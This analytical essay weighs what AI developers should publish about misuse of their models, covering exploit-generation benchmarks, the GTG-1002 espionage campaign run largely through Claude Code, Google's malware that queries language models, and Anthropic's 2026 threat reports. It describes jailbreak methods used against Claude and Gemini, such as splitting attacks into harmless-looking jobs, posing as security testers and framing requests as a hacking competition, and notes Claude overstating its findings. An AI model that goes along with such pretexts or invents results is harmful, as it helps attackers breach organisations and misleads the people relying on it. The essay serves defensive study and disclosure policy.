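Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, used 1,507 flaws and varied the amount of information more finely. The task was to make a program crash by triggering a particular flaw, which is an early step towards an exploit. The same agent, running on GPT-4.1, did steadily better as it received more:

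| What the agent received | Flaws it triggered |
|---|---|
| The program's source code | 3.5% |
| The code and a short description | 9.4% |
| The above and the location of the crash | 13.1% |
| The above and the patch | 17.1% |

The typical description was 24 words long, and it multiplied the success rate by 2.7. However, the agent that had only the code got no credit for finding a different flaw, even though many attackers could have used that flaw just as well. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents without a description found and repaired some flaw in 5% to 23% of tasks, but the intended one in only 2% to 8%. Similarly, a fraudster looking for any pretext that works needs a published one less than the success rates for a single target suggest.

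Later systems do much better with descriptions. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) produced working demonstrations for 83% of the flaws in one test set and 54% in another. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) did so for some flaws that had no public exploit code, so withholding code doesn't make a description safe. Success rates depend heavily on which flaws researchers choose. *FORGE* (2026) lists earlier results that range from 13% for critical flaws in web applications to 77% for a set of JavaScript packages. But scores have risen. The best model in the CyberGym paper scored 22%, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

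Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone applies to models as well as to people. A description of a software flaw helps a model most when the model is capable enough to use it but can't exploit the flaw without it. In the 2024 study, descriptions didn't help GPT-3.5, which failed on every flaw, but they raised GPT-4's success rate by 80 percentage points. They would be little help to a model that could find and exploit the same flaws unaided, and the strongest models are already becoming able to do that for some flaws.

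### From publication to attack

In 2002 and 2003, the first attack on the decoy computers came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, the security company CrowdStrike now finds that when a flaw had public demonstration code, attackers exploited it within 48 hours in 91% of cases, and within 35 minutes in the fastest case. The 91% probably refers to flaws that CrowdStrike saw under attack, since attackers have usually ignored most published flaws. In one widespread campaign, attackers used a tool that had been released to help people detect a flaw, and they needed to make only a small change to turn it into an exploit.

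AI agents can now run much of such a campaign. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a case investigated by the security company GreyNoise. One operator used a few hundred agents, running on a cheap downloadable model, to exploit two flaws disclosed four days earlier in a print-management server. The agents reached their first victim in under four hours and eventually broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools.

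Defenders are far slower. The rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

Publication doesn't cause all of these attacks. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before the patch came out. In 2018 it began on average 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers had used for months could pull such an average down, but the estimate still means that attackers often know about a flaw before anyone publishes it.

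### Would attackers learn it anyway?

Leaving a flaw out of a report may achieve very little if attackers can work it out from the patch. The best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave the company's Mythos Preview model 18 Firefox security patches without the advisories that explain them. The model triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, when most users would have waited another 18 days for the fixed version. Given 21 Windows patches and Microsoft's brief advisories, the model built eight complete exploits at a cost of about $2,000 each.

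Models that a developer cannot supervise can also do this. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that the downloadable model GLM-5.3 could turn unreleased Firefox fixes into exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Google has since reported that an attacker's AI system turned patches into exploits with no human involved, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

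An attacker may not even need a patch to build an exploit. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains software written in the OCaml language, told his AI agent only which general part of the code to look at. The agent had a working exploit in under a minute. When Madhavapeddy posted the fix for discussion, strangers began probing for the flaw within about ten minutes.

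Cheap exploits weaken the case for secrecy. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the exploit would otherwise have cost 30,000, free code added 15 days of danger. If an AI can write the exploit for 2,000, attacks are profitable until users have patched 88% of the machines even without free code, which adds only one more day. Attackers still use public code within hours of its release, so it must save them some effort, but that saving is shrinking.

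The objection therefore holds for software flaws that already have a public patch. Reporting in a misuse case study that hackers exploited such a flaw reveals almost nothing, and it may prompt a slow organisation to install the patch. If the flaw has no patch, Madhavapeddy's experience is a reason to avoid naming even the affected component.

However, much of what is distinctive in a misuse report has no public patch. When a developer updates its filter to catch the staff-training pretext from the payroll case, the change happens on its own computers, so outsiders can't compare the old version with the new one. Public patches also don't reveal the instructions an attacker uses to divide a job among several agents. A report may be the only public source for such details, and omitting them does keep them from people who would not have found them on their own.

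### What to leave out

This evidence supports cutting passages from which a reader could rebuild the malware, including source code, word-for-word prompts and any sufficiently complete account of how the attacker's components fit together. Exploit code can also be used to train models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, trained a small downloadable model on public exploits and improved the quality of its drafts by more than 42.5%, enough to rival some commercial models. An AI judge scored the drafts, so the figure doesn't measure how many would work. One case study would add little to such a collection, but years of them might add more.

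Defenders need to know which signs of an attack to look for, such as the accounts it creates or the servers it contacts. A report can usually list these without explaining how the code works. Detection tools are less safe to publish than these indicators of compromise, as the CrowdStrike case shows, and deserve the same scrutiny as exploit code.

Many sentences in a report help both attackers and defenders, and a developer can test them. It could have its own model attempt the misuse in a closed environment, once using a draft that includes a paragraph it is unsure about publishing and once using the draft without it, and compare the results. If the paragraph sharply raises the success rate and a reviewer from a hospital or a bank has no use for it, the developer should cut it. Trend Micro left out this comparison, which a developer is well placed to make because it can switch off its model's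 safeguards.

The developer should run the test on its strongest model, even if copycats can't yet use anything as good. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading downloadable models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A report stays online for much longer than that, so a paragraph that today's downloadable models can't turn into working malware may be detailed enough for next year's models to do so.

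## Anthropic's and Google's reports of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, Google described malware that calls a language model while it runs. The report linked to samples of the malware and included some of the attackers' prompts. On 13 November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which its own model carried out most of the operation but, unlike Google, published nothing that other organisations could search for in their systems. Security researchers argued about whether the malware Google described mattered, but many doubted whether Anthropic's account was true.

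### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. It built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and combined the results. Claude cooperated because each job looked harmless on its own and the operators claimed to be testing security for legitimate companies.

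Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, worked with authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It also notified industry partners, but didn't say when. Anthropic made the campaign public on 13 November, about two months after detecting it, in the report and a shorter blog post. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) appeared the same day and cited Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. The next day Anthropic corrected a claim in the blog post that the attack had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had received thousands of requests, often several per second.

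The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which Claude mapped networks, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools and wrote little malware of their own. They also seem to have passed their access to other teams once they had what they wanted.

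Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that humans stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The report gives working times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was therefore about 1 to 14%, somewhat below Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20% of total effort.

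Anthropic inferred the split from the volume, speed and pattern of requests. It didn't explain how it weighed an hour of scanning against a minute of judgement, and the security blog mbgsec asked whether the percentages measured lines of code or the importance of the work. The percentages also appear to cover running the attacks but not building the framework used to run them. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called building the framework the hardest part and said it took a lot of human labour. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, so the saving may still have been large.

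Claude also made things up. It often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secrets it had discovered, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What critics found missing

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained the day after publication that the report contained no indicators of compromise. He said the attackers had used off-the-shelf methods that security products already detect, so he saw nothing in the report for defenders to act on. A consultant called Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack, a technology news site. A hacking specialist known as djnn listed what such reports usually contain, including website addresses, file fingerprints and the names of the attackers' tools, and found none of it in Anthropic's.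 BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but got no answer (*Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, 2025).

Other companies had recently published more detail. The Stack pointed to an 8 October report in which the security firm Volexity gave indicators for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. In its October report, OpenAI had matched the behaviour it saw to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Forrester thought it unfair to expect AI developers to write to the standards of the best security vendors. But Anthropic had the indicators and decided not to publish them, so this defence, though reasonable for an inexperienced team, does not explain the omission.

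Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had failed and how often humans had intervened. She suggested that prompts and code samples would help defenders learn. The server addresses Beaumont asked for would help an organisation look for GTG-1002, while an account of Claude's failures would help it prepare for the next group. That account carries more risk, because it would also show a copycat what to fix.

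### How far private sharing helps

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology companies, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. He told CyberScoop that Anthropic didn't want to give them to the general public, but the article includes no reason for that decision. He also didn't say when the partners received the indicators, so the partners may have had two months' warning or almost none.

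A direct warning is better for the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked than a public list they might never read. Anthropic was well placed to give one, because the operators entered their targets into a system that ran on Claude. But the phrase "as appropriate" doesn't make clear whether Anthropic contacted all of the roughly 30 targets. Private sharing also does little to help anyone the group attacked through other tools or through accounts that Anthropic didn't find. As mbgsec pointed out, only those who received the indicators can watch for this group.

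If Beaumont is right that existing products detect the attackers' tools, potential victims lost less from the missing indicators than he implied, but they still lost something. Security teams see scans and password guesses every day, and knowing which addresses were tied to a state espionage group would have helped them decide which attempts to investigate. Many of the addresses were probably out of use by November, but an organisation could still have searched its September logs for them, to find a spy who might remain in its network. Fear of alerting the attackers is a poor reason to withhold such old addresses, since the bans had already alerted them.

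Sharing indicators privately does less to make Anthropic's report verifiable. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, wrote in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* that the report's claims would be stronger with indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from victims, government confirmation and outside analysis of the attack. Partners who hold the indicators can help verify the claims only if they say publicly what they found. Bell wrote within a day of the report's publication and accepted that such confirmation takes time.

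Publishing the indicators would have settled less than some critics suggested. They could have shown that someone attacked these organisations, and perhaps connected the servers to a known group, but not whether a person or a model chose each step. The evidence for the 80 to 90% figure is in Claude's logs, which Anthropic holds. An outside investigator could check a sample of those logs under a confidentiality agreement, without anyone publishing a prompt.

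Some researchers doubted the percentage. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group asked why models would do 90% of what attackers wanted when they so often frustrated everyone else. The agent-run campaign that GreyNoise investigated in 2026 makes Anthropic's account of September 2025 much easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that account.

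Ars Technica also asked why the automation was useful if so few attacks succeeded. Bell put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, taking a "handful" to mean three to five of 30 targets. Nobody can say whether that rate is low without a comparable campaign run by people. Automation can also be worth using even if it fails more often, when it lets one operator do the work of several.

Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons for blaming China. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal everything. Published indicators would have let others test the overlap with known servers, which is potentially the strongest of these points. Working hours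 are easy to fake. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Several people asked why Chinese spies would use an American model that its developer can monitor. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. That is possible, but the choice is less surprising than it seems. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in the same month that several groups linked to China were using Gemini, and Microsoft and OpenAI had described two such groups using OpenAI's models in 2024.

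### Commercial motives

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called Anthropic's report "marketing guff". Parts of it do read like promotion. Anthropic wrote of "multiple firsts" and advised security teams to experiment with AI for defence, which it sells. Sharing evidence privately with partners can't remove the suspicion that the report is marketing, because the public still gets the striking claims without the evidence.

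Such reports also seem good for business. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argued that Anthropic's disclosures had strengthened its reputation for openness, and that hackers' choice of Claude over Chinese models advertised its lead. Forrester agreed that the reports are marketing. Corporate customers hold back because of worries about trust, and each report shows them that the developer detected an attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards. Forrester still wanted security teams to use the reports.

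Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. He made the more serious accusation that Anthropic was using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The report is poorly suited to that purpose, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model and the report recommended better safeguards and more sharing between companies, not limits on open models. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta had released open models.

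Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, but that isn't evidence that it did. Its report admitted that role-play fooled Claude and that Claude invented results, which a pure advertisement probably would not have done. The mistaken speed figure was a small part of the text but did disproportionate damage, because it overstated the point on which readers had to take the company's word, and it appeared in the version most people would read.

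### Whether the report was a plan for attackers

mbgsec made a complaint from the opposite direction, that Anthropic had shared enough of a "blueprint" for any capable hacker to reproduce the approach. This is compatible with the complaint about missing indicators. A general design is no use for finding GTG-1002, but it may help somebody imitate it.

The report probably gave skilled hackers only modest help. mbgsec thought that anyone who could get Claude Code to write a useful program could have run this operation, and CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already described a similar framework for automating much of a ransomware attack. The report named no tools and included no prompts or code, so a copycat still had to build the framework, which Klein considered the hardest part. People of middling skill had more to gain, since they learned that the approach worked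 against real targets and roughly how to divide the labour. The size of that gain is unknown, because mbgsec gave an opinion without testing it.

Anthropic nevertheless published the techniques and withheld the indicators, which is roughly the reverse of the sensible choice in the invented payroll case.

### Malware that calls a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group described five families of malware in its November report:

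| Malware | Use of AI | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write scripts for a ransomware attack | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write commands that collect documents and system details | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | Seen in operations |
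| FRUITSHELL | Contains prompts meant to get it past AI-based security products | Seen in operations |

PROMPTFLUX, which received much of the attention, was unfinished. Its author had switched off the function that would let it update itself, and Google said the malware couldn't break into a network or device. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, was using another malware program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported the same malware under another name, so readers didn't have to rely on Google's account alone.

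The PDF edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report also links the five families to file fingerprints on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service for looking up suspicious files. The report gives some file names but no server addresses. Fingerprints are a weak way to detect PROMPTFLUX, because its author designed it to keep changing. They are more useful as evidence, since researchers can use them to find a sample and check Google's description against it.

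Google also printed in full two of the prompts PROMPTSTEAL used, but they were only for generating ordinary Windows commands that a beginner could look up. They were almost no help to a copycat, and companies that host models could search their logs for the text. The danger of publishing a prompt depends on whether it contains something hard to work out.

Google published little more detail than Anthropic in its cases about Gemini accounts. An Iranian group revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key when it asked Gemini for help with a script. Google used these to disrupt the group but published neither. It did publish phrases that a China-linked group had used to pass off its questions as part of a hacking competition, after Gemini had refused a plainer request. Google said it had since strengthened Gemini against such attempts, though other companies' models may still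 have had the same weakness.

Google took longer than Anthropic to publish. It found PROMPTFLUX in early June and published about five months later, while Anthropic took two months, a delay that Bell wanted it to explain.

### Early warning or inflated threat

O'Flaherty (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, asked security specialists about the malware Google had reported. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, called it a step beyond the hypothetical. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout thought it was the first evidence of AI operating inside an attack as it unfolds. Tony Gee of 3B Data Security considered the discoveries "pretty minor". He cited the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had pointed out that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for evading antivirus software and merely prompts Gemini to supply one. Gee said the malware didn't work because Gemini couldn't do so.

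David Sancho of Trend Micro saw practical weaknesses in malware that must contact a model. It can fail whenever the connection does, and a call to Gemini stands out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. Google had also disabled the access keys, which stopped new infections from working. Only the company that controls access to a model can do this. Google couldn't cut off PROMPTSTEAL this way because it used a downloadable Chinese model through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials.

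Outsiders could check how dangerous some of the malware was. Martin Kraemer of the training company KnowBe4 used VirusTotal's results to report that more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. The security company Splunk published detection rules for PROMPTFLUX in its *Analytics Story*. The rules detect behaviour, such as new scripts in startup folders and unexpected connections to AI services, so they can still work after the malware rewrites itself. Google's report describes much of that behaviour, which suggests that a good account of what malware does can be more useful than its fingerprint.

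Such malware was also rare. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, including programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in their file names. It found only 12 of them on customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025. That period ended before Google published its report, so the count is evidence about the threat Google described but not about what happened afterwards.

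Google's summary was more dramatic than its findings. It announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", yet two of the five malware families were experimental, and Google repeatedly said in the report that state hackers were using Gemini to be more productive rather than to do anything new. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had still seen no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat, but by May it was describing a shift towards attackers using AI on an industrial scale. The November warning was early and somewhat inflated, but it was right about where the threat was heading. Readers could tell how early it was because Google had labelled each family as experimental or operational.

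### Attention and trust

Anthropic's report quickly reached Congress. On 26 November, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to appear at a hearing (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). In its letter to Anthropic, the committee took its account of the attack from the company's own report (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). Logan Graham of Anthropic and Royal Hansen of Google were among the witnesses at the hearing on 17 December (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025). Legislators needed to know that such attacks were happening and had no networks to search, so a narrative without indicators was enough for them.

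The story also changed as others retold it. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Bell repeated Anthropic's mistaken figure of thousands of requests per second. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that there were about 30 US targets, although Anthropic had said that they were in several countries. Each mistake made the attack sound larger, faster or more relevant to American readers. Anthropic was responsible only for the speed figure, but because it was the only source for the whole affair, nobody else had the evidence to correct the record.

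Doubts about one report also carry over to the next. Beaumont said that Anthropic's previous report had been odd too, and suspected that the company omitted indicators to avoid being caught out. The Stack recalled a 2024 blog post in which Anthropic's security chief said that Claude could find complex software flaws, but the example turned out to contain an invented bug. Neither point shows that the GTG-1002 report was wrong, but a developer with a reputation for overstatement has more to gain from publishing evidence, because fewer people will take its word.

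Google sells threat intelligence, which gives it a reason to make threats sound serious, but it has sometimes published findings that reflect badly on its products. In November 2025, Billy Leonard of Google said that safeguards had driven many criminals from mainstream models to underground ones. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, an underground service that its sellers advertised as an independent model, actually ran on commercial products including Gemini. Google also offered the report's indicators in a free collection for registered users, a mild form of tiered access that a small hospital could use as easily as a bank.

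Anthropic has included indicators in later reports on hacking. In November 2025 it could have published some of the old server addresses and asked one of its partners to confirm the findings publicly, without revealing the victims' names or its detection methods. That would have answered Beaumont's main complaint and part of Bell's. Only access to Claude's logs could have resolved the doubts about how much of the work the model did.

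## Anthropic's 2026 reports on hacking

In 2026 Anthropic published two reports on hackers who had used Claude. The first, in June, gave statistics on 832 banned accounts. The second, in September, described six groups in detail but gave no totals. It included indicators of compromise, which critics had said were missing from Anthropic's November 2025 report. The two 2026 reports cover overlapping periods, so readers can use the June statistics to judge how unusual the September cases are.

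### What 832 accounts can show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

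| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening security defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the actor seems to pose, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. For example, an actor might rate 0.8 for threat and 0.9 for the model's contribution, but 0 for harm because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying these ratings gives zero, while adding them with equal weights gives 57 out of 100. Adding keeps such cases visible, but a high score then marks a case as worrying without showing that the attack succeeded.

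The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more requests for help inside networks that the users had already entered. Moving between machines was the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This may be partly circular, because the scoring gives this activity one of the highest weights.

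Technical skill made surprisingly little difference to how many techniques actors used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study. Investigators can therefore no longer assume that a wide range of techniques is the work of an expert.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used eleven months of the same data to measure how new the AI-assisted malware was. For the median observation, researchers already knew of 55 malware programs that did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Unlike any single case, these figures can show a hospital that most attackers who use AI are doing familiar things, so it should finish its ordinary defences before buying protection against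 unusual attacks.

However, MITRE's catalogue has no entry for what worried Guru and colleagues most, the use of AI agents to string the stages of an attack together. Technique counts alone therefore would not have shown why GTG-1002, the espionage group from the November 2025 report, was dangerous. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, yet it scored the maximum of 100.

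The sample is also not random. Anthropic didn't say how many accounts it had banned for hacking in total, and heavy users of Claude were more likely to leave enough detail for the study. Someone who only asked the chatbot for two phishing emails would probably not have qualified. This may be one reason why 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code.

### Six groups in detail

The hacking part of Anthropic's September report runs to 37 pages and covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

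| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | In one breach, took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched for unknown flaws around the clock |
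| GTG-50021 | Russian and Ukrainian speakers | Sold fake discount access to Claude and stole the buyers' credentials |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, seeking an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it |
| GTG-50029 | A French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics |

Anthropic listed indicators for most of these groups, such as the attackers' server addresses, websites and Telegram groups. GTG-10007 appears to be the exception. Anthropic also named the Russian group's malware and gave several operators' online aliases. Diagrams break the attackers' AI workflows into stages, and an appendix lists the "skills", or reusable instructions, that the attackers wrote for the model.

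Anthropic left out the victims' names and the attackers' prompts and code. It also said very little about how the hackers got Claude to cooperate, although its November report had described the cover story that GTG-1002 used. Other AI companies would probably want that explanation most. They need to know whether the attackers lied about their purpose, split the work into harmless pieces or met no refusal at all, but they don't need the exact wording of the prompts.

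Anthropic also tried to assess uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor could do with the model than without it. It looked at the speed, scale and depth of attacks. One attacker went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic didn't say how long a similar attacker would take without AI, so readers can't work out the uplift from that figure.

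Anthropic treated software flaws inconsistently. GTG-10007 found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and Anthropic sensibly withheld the product's name. In the hacktivist's case, however, it named a widely used web-publishing program and described the type of flaw. It called the flaw previously undocumented but didn't say whether a patch existed. An AI agent can now find a flaw within minutes of learning roughly where to look, so Anthropic should have named the program only if its developers had already fixed the flaw. Anthropic said it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but didn't say whether it had warned the makers of either product.

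The report had a much better reception than the one in November. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that security experts had largely applauded it. Martin praised its depth and its indicators, which OpenAI's reports lacked, but noted that it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. The article quotes only one expert, so it is weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

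That expert was David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on adversarial security at Google. He expected some journalists to write that Claude had been used for crime without mentioning that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. If nobody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, he warned, "they'll stop". Agranovich has worked for two companies that publish these reports, so he has some stake in how they are received. Still, his warning gives critics a good reason to distinguish between a developer that reports misuse and one that has none on record.

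### Malware that agents rebuild

In the past, a spy group would write its own malware, use it until security companies learned to recognise it, and then spend time and money on a replacement. GTG-20006 handed much of this cycle to AI agents. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if any did, changed and rebuilt it until none did. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

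Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but added that attackers could outpace them "at least in theory". The case shows that a capable group has automated the cycle, but we don't know how well the automation worked, because Anthropic didn't report how long a rebuild took or how often the new version escaped detection.

Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) supplies some of the missing dates. It was published on 31 July, thanks Anthropic and OpenAI, and describes how the same group attacked travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft linked the activity to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Anthropic's attribution agrees. This confirmation is only partly independent because the two companies worked together, but Microsoft could see malware and networks that Anthropic could not. Nobody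 offered comparable public support for Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

Microsoft listed 12 indicators and the date it first saw each one. It first saw nine of them in July, and half less than four weeks before it published the list. The oldest, a server used to control the malware, dated from February. Both file fingerprints were from July, although the Wi-Fi attacks had begun by early May. This is consistent with the group rebuilding its malware often, but Microsoft may have listed only the newest files. We also can't tell from first-seen dates when the group stopped using something.

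How much a delay matters depends on how quickly attackers replace each kind of trace. If a trace lasts *L* days on average and attackers are equally likely to replace it on any day, the share still in use after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*L*). The lifetimes below are invented. The delays are two days, the 41 days between Microsoft's report and Anthropic's, and the roughly nine months between Anthropic's earliest case and its report.

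| Average life of the trace | Still in use after 2 days | After 41 days | After 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, such as an automatically rebuilt program | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days, such as a rented server | 94% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 years, such as a favourite way of breaking in | 99.7% | 95% | 69% |

On these assumptions, a fingerprint of rebuilt malware is worth sharing within hours, but after a month it is hardly useful except to people who can search their old records. Sharing old server addresses can even do harm, because cloud companies reassign them, and an organisation that blocks one from last winter may be blocking an innocent business.

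### Details that last longer

Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, argued that defenders against AI attacks need to detect behaviour as well as traditional indicators. For example, GTG-20006's agents could change how a program looked, but a program meant to steal passwords still has to find them and send them somewhere. Verizon's figures also support this argument, since they show that most AI-assisted malware performs functions that security companies have seen many times.

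Microsoft published searches that rely on behaviour. One looks for program files that appear within two minutes of a device testing its Wi-Fi connection, whatever those files contain. It still works if the group rebuilds the malware, as long as the group delivers it in the same way. But it produces more false alarms, because travellers also download harmless files. Another search looks for the folder and service names that the malware used. It should produce fewer false alarms, but the operators can evade it by changing a name.

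The most durable help was Microsoft's advice that organisations block a particular sign-in method wherever they don't need it. The method is meant for devices that can't show an ordinary login page, and the group tricked people into using it to approve the attackers' login. Midnight Blizzard had been using the trick since August 2024, so the advice would have been useful for nearly two years before the report, while most of the indicators were a few weeks old. Blocking the method also closes this way in even if the attackers change their malware.

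Publishing a detection method can make it stop working sooner. One of the group's programs contained comments on how its code avoided Microsoft's detection signatures, so at least one of the program's developers was tracking what defenders could see. Agents can test malware against a commercial product or a published rule, but not against a rule that a bank wrote and kept private. AI developers can publish advice such as blocking a login method without much concern, because it works even if attackers read it. Rules that are easy to evade are better shared with defenders first.

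### Did the November report spread the method?

Anthropic wrote in September that the method it had described in November 2025, in which AI agents run most of an attack, had "now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". It cited freely available attack frameworks but didn't discuss whether its own 2025 report had helped the method spread.

The order of events fits that explanation. Newspapers around the world repeated the November report's news, and some of the groups in the September report were moderately skilled, like the people most likely to benefit from that news. But several other causes would have produced the same order.

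Free frameworks are the best documented of them. PentAGI, for example, is a free download that includes agents and the code that coordinates them. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used public frameworks of this kind. These frameworks gave the attackers working software, whereas the November report only contained a description.

Attackers can also learn the method from ordinary AI products. GTG-20006 ran its workflows on Claude Code skills, a standard feature that programmers use legitimately. Anyone who has divided a programming job among several agents already understands the basic idea. Models have improved too, and a model that invents fewer results would make the same framework more useful even if attackers had learned nothing new.

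Some of the apparent spread may also be due to better detection. Guru and colleagues describe building new ways to detect agents that carry out several stages of an attack by themselves. With these, investigators will find more cases, including in groups that were already using such agents.

The 832-account study can't settle the matter, because the second half of its period began around September 2025, about two months before the November report. Some or all of the rise in risk scores could have come before publication. Monthly figures would narrow this down, and Anthropic presumably has them. It could also look for evidence that distinguishes between the causes:

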